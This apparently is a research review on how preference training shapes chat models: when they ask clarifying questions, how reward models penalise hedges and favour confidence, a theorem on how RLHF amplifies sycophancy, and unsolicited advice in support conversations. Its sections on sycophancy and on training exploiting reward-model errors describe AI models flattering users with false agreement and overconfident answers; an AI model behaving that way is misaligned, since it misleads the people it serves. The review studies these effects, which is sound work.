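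| Act | Supervised training only | With DPO added | With PPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 15.2% (0.19) | 11.2% (0.12) | 12.1% (0.13) |
| Acknowledgement | 16.7% (0.29) | 16.1% (0.18) | 14.1% (0.20) |
| Clarification | 2.2% (0.14) | 2.1% (0.05) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Preference training again reduced agreement for every act. Follow-up questions also became less common, while the frequency of clarifications hardly changed. This is the strongest evidence here that training on human choices can make a model worse at choosing when to ask questions, but it doesn't show which of the raters' preferences was responsible. Raters might have marked questions down, or they might have rewarded long, complete answers, which leave less for the model to ask about.

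The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to ask more questions. Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements like a trained therapist, without overusing them. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent of messages, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. The kappa for their placement rose from 0.12 to 0.26, still below the counsellors' 0.36. Clarifications reached 1.2 per cent of messages, but the model placed them slightly worse than chance. The researchers note that constant questions and acknowledgements can be irritating, so simply asking more questions is a poor goal.

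### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues instead changed what the comparison measures. In their double-turn labelling, the label for a question depends on what happens after the user replies:

1. The model writes several candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer to a factual question.
2. Simulated users reply to each clarifying question. Each simulated user is looking for a different one of the answers that human annotators had already found for the factual question.
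3. The model uses each reply to write a final answer for that user.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they were looking for. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

The football question has two simulated users, one for each sport. A direct answer about soccer satisfies one of them and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question can satisfy both and score 1. If the original question has only one reading, the direct answer and the clarifying question can both score 1, and the tie rule then favours the direct answer, which amounts to a very small penalty for asking.

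A more realistic penalty for asking would depend on how common each reading is. The method counts each distinct answer as one user, so a reading that one person in a hundred has in mind can carry as much weight as the obvious one. In the earlier example, where 90 per cent of users have the same reading in mind, the method would favour asking even if most users found the question a nuisance.

The researchers trained three small open models with DPO on these labels and tested them on AmbigQA, a dataset of real search queries that people have checked for ambiguity. The test set has 1,172 ambiguous questions, with an average of 3.7 answers each, and 788 unambiguous ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the answers a system gives and the answers the users wanted. A perfect match scores 100.

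| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Zhang and colleagues put the advantage of double-turn labels over single-turn scores at 4 to 5 per cent in F1. Both systems in that comparison always ask a question, and the single-turn scores came from an existing reward model. The result therefore shows that this reward model was worse at picking out useful questions, not that it or any human rater would have chosen a direct answer over a question.

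The simulated users also make asking look easier than it is. Each simulated user already had the answer, unlike a real person looking up a fact. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give hints that a real user couldn't. These hints may partly explain why asking raised scores even on questions with only one answer, where a user should have nothing to clarify.

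In the last row of the table, the system decides for itself whether to ask, which is closer to what a chat model needs. It scored higher than a system that answered directly but lower than one that always asked, partly because F1 includes no penalty for the extra turn. Zhang and colleagues report a 3 per cent improvement in accuracy over existing methods at deciding when to ask.

That improvement depends on the measure. The researchers counted a decision to answer directly as correct if the question was unambiguous and the answer was right. The Llama 2 version was 61.9 per cent accurate by this measure, against 55.4 per cent for a system that asked equally often but at random. When the researchers compared its decisions with human labels of which questions were ambiguous, its accuracy was 53.7 per cent, barely above the 52.1 per cent for random decisions. A separate classifier, trained only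 to decide when to ask, reached 59.0 per cent. Some of the difference may be sensible, since asking helps little if the model can't use the reply.

### Longer conversations

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had already tried rewarding a model's questions for their later effects, using everyday requests such as advice on wine or jobs. One model asked questions, and a second played a user whose personality and tastes were hidden from the first. GPT-4, which could see them, wrote an ideal answer. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each combination of request and user, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the first model on it. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks.

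The method can easily produce the opposite fault. Andukuri and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for good questions may ask questions all the time and lose the ability to answer. To prevent this, they also trained the model on its own final answers. Without that step, it became worse at answering.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the approach to whole tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. A simulated user continues the conversation after each possible reply, and the reply earns a score based on how these continuations turn out:

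score = average over continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

Task success measures the final document, program or solution. The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge rates interactivity. A question scores high only if the rest of the conversation makes up for the time it takes, so the formula includes a version of the term c from the earlier example.

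One of the paper's coding examples compares the two ways of scoring. A user wants a function that uses a particular programming library to split a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but that code also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply first asks what the user prefers. An AI judge of helpfulness favoured the immediate code because it seemed more complete. When Wu and colleagues looked two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher. In simulation, the model that answered immediately still produced wrong code after the user corrected its assumptions, while the model that asked produced code that passed all the tests.

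A broader comparison supports the structural argument more firmly. For document editing, the researchers trained several versions of the model on task success, efficiency and interactivity. They judged these from the immediate reply alone for one version, and up to three turns ahead for the others. The versions trained with a longer look-ahead did better, and the length of the look-ahead was the main difference between them. Because the scores came from simulated users and automatic judges, the experiment shows what single-turn scoring can miss but not how human raters would behave.

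Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with help from one of three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM, the same model with the new training. Compared with the plain model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. This is good evidence that people can like a model that asks questions well. None of the participants used a model with extra training on single-turn scores, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from rewarding replies for their effect on later turns and how much came from further training in general.

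The assistant that relied only on an instruction to ask questions was the slowest of the three. Wu and colleagues found that it often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over". Someone also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Raters who have used assistants like these have good reason to be wary of questions.

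Most of this work relies on simulated users because human judgements of longer conversations are scarce. *InterMT* (2025) introduces a dataset of human preferences over conversations that mix text and images, and describes preference data for multi-turn dialogue as underexplored. Until such data are common, training a model to account for later turns depends on how well another model can simulate its users.

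Asking only when necessary also remains hard. Wu and colleagues trained a version of CollabLLM on coding, then tested it with questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4 per cent for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.3 per cent of the unambiguous questions directly, while GPT-4o answered 95.6 per cent. If a needless question is as bad as a missing one, these figures imply that CollabLLM does better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38 per cent of the questions are ambiguous.

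## How training enlarges a small preference

People choose the more confident of two answers about three times in five, judging by the figures from Findeis and colleagues. A model that copied this preference would still give plenty of tentative answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training exaggerates raters' preferences. Their paper is about models that agree with a user's false belief, but its central theorem covers any behaviour measurable on a bounded scale. The worked examples below extend the theorem to decisive answers, which the paper does not do.

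### How a score becomes a habit

The theorem concerns the last step of the standard method, in which training maximises the average score minus β times drift. Shapira and colleagues measure optimisation pressure by the reciprocal of that β. Call it b, so that b = 1/β and a higher b means harder training. For any message, the model that maximises the formula gives each answer this probability:

new probability = starting probability × exp(b × score) / Z

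Z is the average of exp(b × score) over the starting model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training only changes how likely the model is to give each answer it could already give, according to the answer's score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7 when b is 1, and by about 148 when b is 5.

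The change in how often the model shows a behaviour, such as being decisive, is then

change = Cov(behaviour, exp(b × score)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So decisive answers become more common exactly when they tend to have larger weights, whatever the reason for their high scores.

If every answer is either decisive or not, the formula becomes

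change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of decisive answers, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The term p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model is decisive half the time. It approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1, because nearly all the answers available to training are then of the same kind.

When the pressure b is weak, exp(b × score) is close to 1 + b × score. The share of decisive answers, p, then changes by roughly b × p × (1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of decisive and other answers, so whether it rises or falls depends only on which average is higher.

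### A 55 per cent preference

Suppose raters choose a decisive answer over an otherwise equal one 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the decisive answer's score is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that scores depend only on whether an answer is decisive, and that the starting model is decisive half the time. When b is 5, a decisive answer has exp(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7, times the weight of any other answer. Decisive answers then make up 2.7/3.7 of the total, or 73 per cent.

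| How often raters choose the decisive answer | Score gap | Decisive share, b = 1 | Decisive share, b = 5 | Decisive share, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 92% | 99% |

The top row is close to the preference against hedges that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data, and the bottom row matches the preference for confident statements on Chatbot Arena. Either preference may exist partly because the favoured answers were better, in which case some of the increase is justified.

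When b is 1, the model in this example is decisive exactly as often as raters choose decisive answers. When b is higher, the model is decisive more often than that, even though the reward model is accurate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, using an example where raters prefer one answer by 51 to 49 per cent and training that maximises the score with no penalty produces that answer every time. They propose replacing the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best possible model reproduces the raters' proportions. This would stop the overshoot but keep the raters' bias, so if they chose decisive answers 55 per cent of the time, the model would be decisive 55 per cent of the time.

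Real settings can amplify a preference much more than those in the table. Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.01, which corresponds to a b of 100. At that setting, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a decisive answer by about 500 million. A real training run may stop well short of the optimum this calculation assumes, but the result suggests that a drift penalty this small would do little to contain even a slight preference.

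A low starting share of decisive answers offers only partial protection. If the starting model gives decisive answers 5 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.20 with b at 10 raises that share to 28 per cent. The increase is smaller in percentage points than the one from 50 to 88 per cent, but decisive answers become more than five times as common.

Developers can also apply pressure without any training, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar condition for this method. In the 55 per cent example, the best of four samples is decisive unless none of the four is, which happens one time in sixteen, so the method returns a decisive answer 94 per cent of the time.

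That figure depends heavily on the assumption that scores within each group are equal. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average gap stays at 0.20, the best of four is decisive only about 55 per cent of the time. The table's shares for a gap of 0.20 don't change, provided the scores vary in the same way in both groups.

If the scores of decisive and hedged answers vary differently, harder training can reverse the effect. Suppose every decisive answer scores 1, while hedged answers score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the rest of the time. Decisive answers have the higher average, and their share rises from 50 to 55 per cent when b is 0.5. But under harder training, with b at 2, their share falls to 15 per cent because training so strongly favours the few hedged answers that score 3. Shapira and colleagues construct a general case of this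 kind. This suggests that raters who strongly reward well-reasoned doubt could protect it even if they dislike most hedges.

### From raters' choices to a gap in scores

Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to comparisons between an answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. If raters choose the first with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P/(1 − P)). They measure rater bias as the average of these log-odds over all such pairs. If data are unlimited and some set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit the raters' choices, this average equals the gap between the average scores of the two kinds of answer.

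The gap can be negative even when decisive answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten decisive answers are ordinary and beat a hedged answer 60 per cent of the time, while the rest are reckless and win only 1 per cent of the time. Decisive answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09 because the reckless ones almost always lose. Very weak training would therefore make the model slightly less decisive. When b is 1, though, the decisive share rises from 50 to 57 per cent, because training nearly eliminates the reckless answers and favours the ordinary ones. Comparing average scores can therefore mislead unless the training pressure is slight.

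Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that a bias towards agreement may arise because raters share the user's misconception. This is most likely when the rater wrote the message, so they expect more bias from people who judge answers to their own prompts. A preference for decisive answers need not depend on who wrote the prompt.

Comparisons alone can show how raters differ from each other, but not whether a preference they share is a bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that the same votes are equally consistent with the trait making answers better and with every rater being biased towards it to the same degree.

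All these results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not fully meet any of these conditions. If no set of scores can fit the raters' choices, the predicted direction of the effect can be wrong. In their four-answer counterexample, the average log-odds favour the behaviour by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores put it 0.07 behind. A reward model trained on limited data also makes its own errors, which hard training can exploit, so a finished model may acquire habits that no rater wanted.

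Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but not a preference that raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which raters tend to favour text to which the starting model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. The paper notes that such effects persist as the preference data grow.

### Testing the prediction

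Shapira and colleagues tested how often a reward gap occurs in practice by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The correction scored higher on most prompts, and the theory predicts that weak training would make the model less sycophantic on those.

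They tested this prediction with best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version with only supervised training.

The best-of-N result supports the theory, but the test was fairly easy because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The experiment also started with already trained reward models, so it did not test whether biased raters had produced the gap. The agreeing and correcting replies came from separate instructions, so they may also have differed in style. Shapira and colleagues warn that reward models may favour assertive wording or fewer hedges regardless of accuracy. If so, part of the measured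 preference for agreement could be a preference for decisive answers.

Ferrara and colleagues tested how a known bias in simulated raters carried over to a trained model. They signed each answer in a public dataset with a first name that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated raters then voted on the answers, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards particular kinds of name. Given two otherwise equal answers, a rater with that bias would choose the one with the favoured kind of name about seven times in ten. After DPO, a model that had started out balanced signed with the favoured kind of name 96 per cent of the time.

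This is the clearest demonstration of training enlarging a small preference, because a signature has nothing to do with the quality of an answer and the researchers knew the size of the bias. However, the raters were artificial and the trait was unusually easy to detect. With real raters, DPO made answers longer, but that result is harder to interpret because length can be useful.

### Reward models and stated confidence

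*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence itself. The researchers took answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with 0 to 3, whether the dataset marked that answer as better or worse.

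The answers were otherwise identical, so quality can't explain the difference. But ordinary preference data rarely include confidence stated as a number, so the unfamiliar format may have affected the reward models' scores. The result shows a bias in those scores, but it doesn't show that raters share it.

Leng and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. Models with only supervised training gave a range of values, while versions with preference training mostly gave values near the top of the scale. But higher stated confidence did not always mean worse calibration. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in nine of twelve comparisons with the supervised version. On mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from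 55 to 74 per cent, which narrowed the gap even though the model remained overconfident.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested verbal hedges by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to factual, reasoning and mathematics questions. Five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, then scored the answers. An ideal reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

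When the correct answer had a hedge and the wrong one did not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The oldest, from the OpenAssistant project, lost 9.4, but it already barely distinguished right from wrong answers to the mathematics problems. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, one of the newer models scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one only 2 per cent of the time. There were exceptions, including a reward model that scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63 per cent of the time on one set of questions.

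Fein and colleagues used full answers and knew which were correct, so their results are better evidence than those of Zhou and colleagues, who scored incomplete openings. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models often penalise appropriate hedges. They did not compare the models' scores with the choices of the people behind the training data, so the penalty could still be much larger than any human dislike of hedges.

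### Correcting the reward

Fein and colleagues also removed most of the penalty with a simple method. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers as a "hedging" direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. The average penalty for each reward model was then between −3.6 and 1.8 points, with no loss of average accuracy on a general test. The corrected models mostly favoured plain wording where they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where they had not. The same method could not remove a bias towards agreeing with users without also harming useful agreement.

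They did not train a chat model on the hedge-corrected scores, so the effect on its answers is unknown. Their results for length also show that a correction can overshoot. Developers had curated the data for newer reward models to discourage long-windedness, and one of these models picked the correct answer 81 per cent of the time when that answer was concise but only 56 per cent when it was wordy.

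Leng and colleagues did train chat models, using two corrections for stated confidence:

- **PPO-M** changes the reward model. Extra training pairs contain the same answer with high and low confidence, and the reward model learns to favour high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected.
- **PPO-C** changes the calculation. It scores the answer without its stated confidence and compares the result with a running average. High confidence then earns extra reward on an above-average answer and loses reward on a below-average one.

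On the common-sense questions, Llama 3's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C. Accuracy was 76 to 77 per cent in all three, and scores on a test of conversation hardly changed. But neither method checks the facts, so a wrong answer that raters like still counts as good, and the correction would encourage the model to state it confidently.

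Shapira and colleagues instead derive a penalty to subtract from the score of every answer that shows the unwanted behaviour:

penalty = (1/b) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the 55 per cent example the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the gap and keeps the decisive share at 50 per cent. They prove that, among models that show the behaviour no more often than the starting model, the penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary result, as measured by drift. They did not train a model with the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already reduced sycophancy in open models by subtracting a related penalty, but did not test whether the smallest effective penalty preserves more of the benefits of training.

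The penalty is harder to apply to decisiveness than to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues apply it to sycophancy only when the user's belief is false, but many messages deserve a decisive answer. The starting model's level of decisiveness may also be wrong. Ferrara and colleagues correct for the raters' bias by estimating it separately during DPO. This removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift towards the favoured signatures, but a developer still has to decide how common the trait should be. Both approaches need a reliable way to detect the trait, and people often disagree about which of two answers is more confident.

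Another option, proposed in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, is to add comparisons in which the answer with the biased feature is explicitly marked as the worse one.

Developers can reward calibration directly when a computer can check the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small open models. Models that earned points only for correct answers became the most overconfident. Calibration was good in most tests when the reward included the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

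*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the plain difference between a model's stated confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) instead of the square of that difference. The plain difference would favour overconfidence. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70 per cent confidence and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. With the square, the penalties would be 0.21 and 0.30. The paper also points out that such a penalty needs known correct answers, which open-ended conversations usually lack.

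## Advice given to people who wanted to be heard

Someone who writes "I got passed over for the promotion again" has not asked a question. A chat model could reply with unsolicited advice, such as five ways to raise the matter with a manager, or with a listening response, such as saying that this must sting and asking what happened.

Researchers define unsolicited advice in slightly different ways. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) call guidance unsolicited whenever a supporter gives it without first asking whether the other person wants it. They score three listening behaviours: encouraging the person to say more, validating their feelings, and paraphrasing what they said to show understanding.

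*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, uses the broader category "directive stance" for replies that give advice, instructions or action steps instead of exploring the problem with the user. It treats premature reassurance as a separate fault. A reply such as "You'll be fine" contains no advice, but it can end a conversation as quickly as advice does.

### Cases near the line

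Some complaints are indirect requests for help, even though a complaint with no question in it seems to call for listening. A tenant who writes that the heating has been off for a week may want sympathy or may hope to learn what the landlord has to do, and the words alone don't show which.

Most people would take "I don't know what to do" as an opening for suggestions, so advice in reply is not clearly unsolicited, although it still fails Kumar and colleagues' test if the supporter doesn't ask first. A reply that only reflects the user's words can be useless to such a user. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025) describes a small model trained for therapy conversations that sometimes answered "My ex keeps texting me, and I don't know how to respond" with "So you're not sure how to respond?"

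Unsolicited advice can be right when a person is at risk. Someone who mentions a plan to hurt themselves may need the number of a crisis line even if they did not ask for it, so not all unsolicited advice should be counted as a mistake. Public preference data offer little guidance on such cases, and HelpSteer3 left out requests for advice about suicidal feelings.

### Advice between people

Kumar and colleagues summarise earlier research on human conversation, which found that people feel heard when a listener encourages them to go on, validates their emotions and shows understanding. Giving unsolicited advice, dismissing the person's feelings and turning the conversation to oneself make people feel less heard. Kumar and colleagues add that the same phrase can be validating in one context and patronising in another, which makes good listening hard to reduce to rules.

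Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change, and its coding manual counts advice given without the client's permission as a departure from the method. In *Muffin*, a study of emotional support systems, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that people usually see advice as helpful, but that advice without permission can work less well than using no particular technique.

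Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, cite earlier findings that therapists may damage their relationship with a client if they try to solve the client's problems before showing empathy. The researchers also analysed 259 motivational interviewing conversations that experts had sorted into high and low quality. Therapists in the high-quality conversations used problem-solving 9.2 percentage points less often than those in the low-quality ones, and first reflected the client's emotions 5.3 turns earlier.

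Those figures are partly circular. The experts applied the principles of motivational interviewing when they sorted the conversations, so a therapist who gave a lot of advice was unlikely to get the "high quality" label. Chiu and colleagues had no data on whether the clients got better.

Kumar and colleagues observed how ordinary people respond. They asked 968 participants in the United States to support a conversation partner who had, for example, lost a job or learned of a relative's cancer. A language model played the partner and had instructions to act like someone who wanted to feel heard, so nearly any advice was unsolicited by design. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Another model rated each of six behaviours from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings:

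score = (encouraging + validating + understanding) − (advice + self-focus + dismissal)

About 22 per cent of the participants' messages fell into a group that included advice, self-focus and dismissal. Participants seldom noticed this. They said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" in 87 per cent of cases, while the rating model agreed in 9 per cent. Participants' ratings of their own general empathy had almost no relation to their scores.

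Advice-giving was easy to change. Two instructional videos totalling 92 seconds reduced it by 0.56 standard deviations compared with no instruction, about as much as personal feedback from an AI coach did. Participants seem to have given advice by default, without deciding that it was the best reply.

Kumar and colleagues recruited participants online, much as researchers recruit many raters. A rater who would give advice in the same situation may see nothing wrong with a model that does so. That would fit the claim that rater preferences contribute to unsolicited advice, but the experiment did not test whether raters judge models this way.

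### How often models give advice

Chiu and colleagues compared four language models with human therapists. They told each model to act as a professional therapist and gave it real conversations from transcripts of public videos. The model wrote the therapist's next message or, in a second version, held a whole conversation with a simulated client.

A GPT-based classifier then labelled the techniques in each message. It chose from 13 in five groups:

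- reflections on the client's needs, emotions, values, conflicts, strengths, or the consequences of their behaviour
- questions about experiences, perspectives or emotions
- solutions, divided into problem-solving and planning
- normalising, which means telling the client that their reaction is common
- psychoeducation, which means explaining psychology or how therapy works

The classifier scored 57.7 per cent on macro-F1, which averages performance over all the techniques, compared with 14.1 per cent for random guessing. At that score it mislabelled many messages, so the comparison between models and people is sound only if it made similar mistakes on messages from both.

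The first two columns of figures below show how much more often each model used problem-solving than the average human therapist, in percentage points. The last column shows how each model's rate changed when the researchers told it to do less problem-solving.

| Model | All messages | After the client shared negative emotions | Rate before and after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +31.9 | +18.1 | 47.6% → 26.5% |
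| GPT-3.5 | +23.1 | +16.6 | 40.1% → 39.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | +19.9 | +14.2 | 34.3% → 20.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | +8.5 | none reported | 28.0% → 12.4% |

All four models used problem-solving more often than even the low-quality human therapists. The gap was smaller after clients shared negative emotions than overall, so the models leaned towards solutions throughout, not especially when someone was upset. Three of the models also started planning with the client 1.8 to 3.2 turns earlier than the average therapist.

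Like high-quality therapists, all four models reflected clients' emotions more often than the average therapist, by 3.4 to 7.9 points. But GPT-4 asked about clients' experiences 14.2 points less often than average and about their emotions 9.5 points less often. Its typical fault was to acknowledge the feeling and move on to a solution without finding out more. In the support conversations that Shaikh and colleagues studied, GPT-3.5 also asked fewer follow-up questions than people did.

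Much of the advice appears to be a default, since three of the four models gave far less of it when told to (last column). A separate instruction also raised GPT-4's questions about experiences from 29.9 to 57.0 per cent. Chiu and colleagues point out that most people who are upset won't write such an instruction.

In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) assessed model therapists from the client's side. A language model played a client with assigned problems and symptoms, talked to a model therapist and then filled in clinical questionnaires. The simulated clients rated their relationship with the model therapists about as highly as clients in the human sessions did. Their reported feelings about the session were less positive than in high-quality human therapy but more positive than in low-quality therapy.

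The model therapists' replies averaged 49 to 83 words, while good human therapists averaged 25. The models used words about emotion 1.3 to 2.2 times as often and relied heavily on phrases such as "That is really tough". Human therapists more often helped clients explore what they felt. The study found a similar combination of frequent sympathy and little exploration, although it did not measure advice and its clients were not people.

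### Newer models

These models are now old, and results for their successors are mixed. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to count faults in conversations with synthetic help-seekers. Premature problem-solving occurred an average of 1.0 times for GPT-4.1 (interval 0.43 to 1.71) and 0.71 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.29 to 1.29). Both intervals were wide, and they overlapped. Neither model ever rushed past an emotion, so their early solutions evidently came with some acknowledgement of the feeling.

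*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested models on 30 scenarios in which users signalled that they did not want problem-solving. GPT-5 held back advice less than the older GPT-4.1 did. In one scenario, a user named Jerome wrote that he did not want a "huddle script", and GPT-5's next reply contained a bulleted three-step list. According to the paper, GPT-5 was neither unkind nor unaware of the feelings involved, but it treated them as problems to solve.

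The 30 scenarios are good evidence that a capable model can ignore a fairly clear signal. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose scenarios that contained the signal. They also don't show why GPT-5 did worse, because the two models differ in far more than their raters.

Telling a model to act as a therapist may itself encourage it to offer solutions. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) found that models playing a therapist often focused on diagnosis and neglected the rest of the role. They read ordinary difficulties as symptoms and offered interpretations when a clarifying question would have been better. Chiu and colleagues gave all their models this role, so their figures may overstate how much advice the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

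Two studies suggest the opposite. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had outside raters assess replies from an AI and from people. The AI was better at offering emotional support without excessive practical suggestions. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the supporter in their own task. All four models' conversations scored high on a scale that subtracts points for advice, though their replies were much more alike than the human ones.

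The studies may disagree partly because they compared models with different groups of people. Chiu and colleagues used therapists, who have learned to hold advice back. Kumar and colleagues used members of the public, many of whom gave advice freely. A model could easily give more advice than a therapist but less than a well-meaning friend. The task matters too, because instructions to offer empathic support give a model a hint that an ordinary user may leave out.

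### Whether raters choose the advice

Chiu and colleagues suggest RLHF as a "likely, plausible reason" for the excess problem-solving. They argue that RLHF trains models to help users with tasks and rewards the helpfulness of the next reply, while therapy aims at change over many sessions. They add that the reward reflects the judgement of a third person without relevant expertise, but they did not test any of these explanations.

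None of the studies described here shows raters of training data choosing advice over listening. The claim that raters' preferences lead to unsolicited advice is therefore a conjecture, with less support than the claim that they lead to confident wording. A direct test would give raters the same message with two replies of similar quality, one recommending an action and one only acknowledging what the person said, and record which they chose.

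The closest evidence comes from recipients, who judge replies to their own problems and know whether those replies helped them, and from third-party raters, who judge replies to other people's problems. The two groups are easy to confuse, and most raters of training data are in the second.

Recipients in *AI can help people feel heard* felt more heard after AI-generated messages than after human ones, though the effect weakened when they learned an AI had written them. The outside raters noted that the AI's messages avoided excessive suggestions, which is consistent with recipients preferring less advice. But the AI was also better at detecting emotions, which may have mattered more.

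Third-party raters can also favour listening, at least when asked about empathy. Kumar and colleagues gave 150 new participants pairs of conversations about the same problem and asked which showed better empathic communication. Participants chose the conversation with the higher six-part score 51 per cent of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73 per cent when they differed by five, and 93 per cent when they differed by ten.

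This result shows that ordinary people can recognise good listening as observers. It is weak evidence about advice in particular, because none of the six behaviours individually was a significant predictor of their choices. The question also directed them towards empathy, whereas raters of training data usually judge which reply is more helpful. Someone could find one reply more empathetic and the other more helpful.

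*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* appears to show a preference for well-reasoned replies over compassionate or curious ones, so such raters may well disfavour listening when the question is general. However, a well-reasoned reply need not contain advice. Shaikh and colleagues found that preference training made follow-up questions rarer in support conversations, but they did not measure whether advice took their place.

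Another group of studies uses "preference" to mean a model's habit of choosing one emotional support strategy over others, which need not come from raters. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Kang and colleagues among findings that language models favour particular strategies. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model falls back on a favourite strategy when it doesn't know which one suits the situation.

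Advice could also come to dominate without any bias among raters. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who send a certain kind of complaint want a plan and 40 per cent want to talk, and nothing in the message shows which. Raters who guess in the same proportions choose the plan 60 per cent of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a score about 0.41 points higher. If a model starts out offering a plan half the time, training with b at 5 would raise that to 88 per cent, and the rate would be the same for users who wanted to talk.

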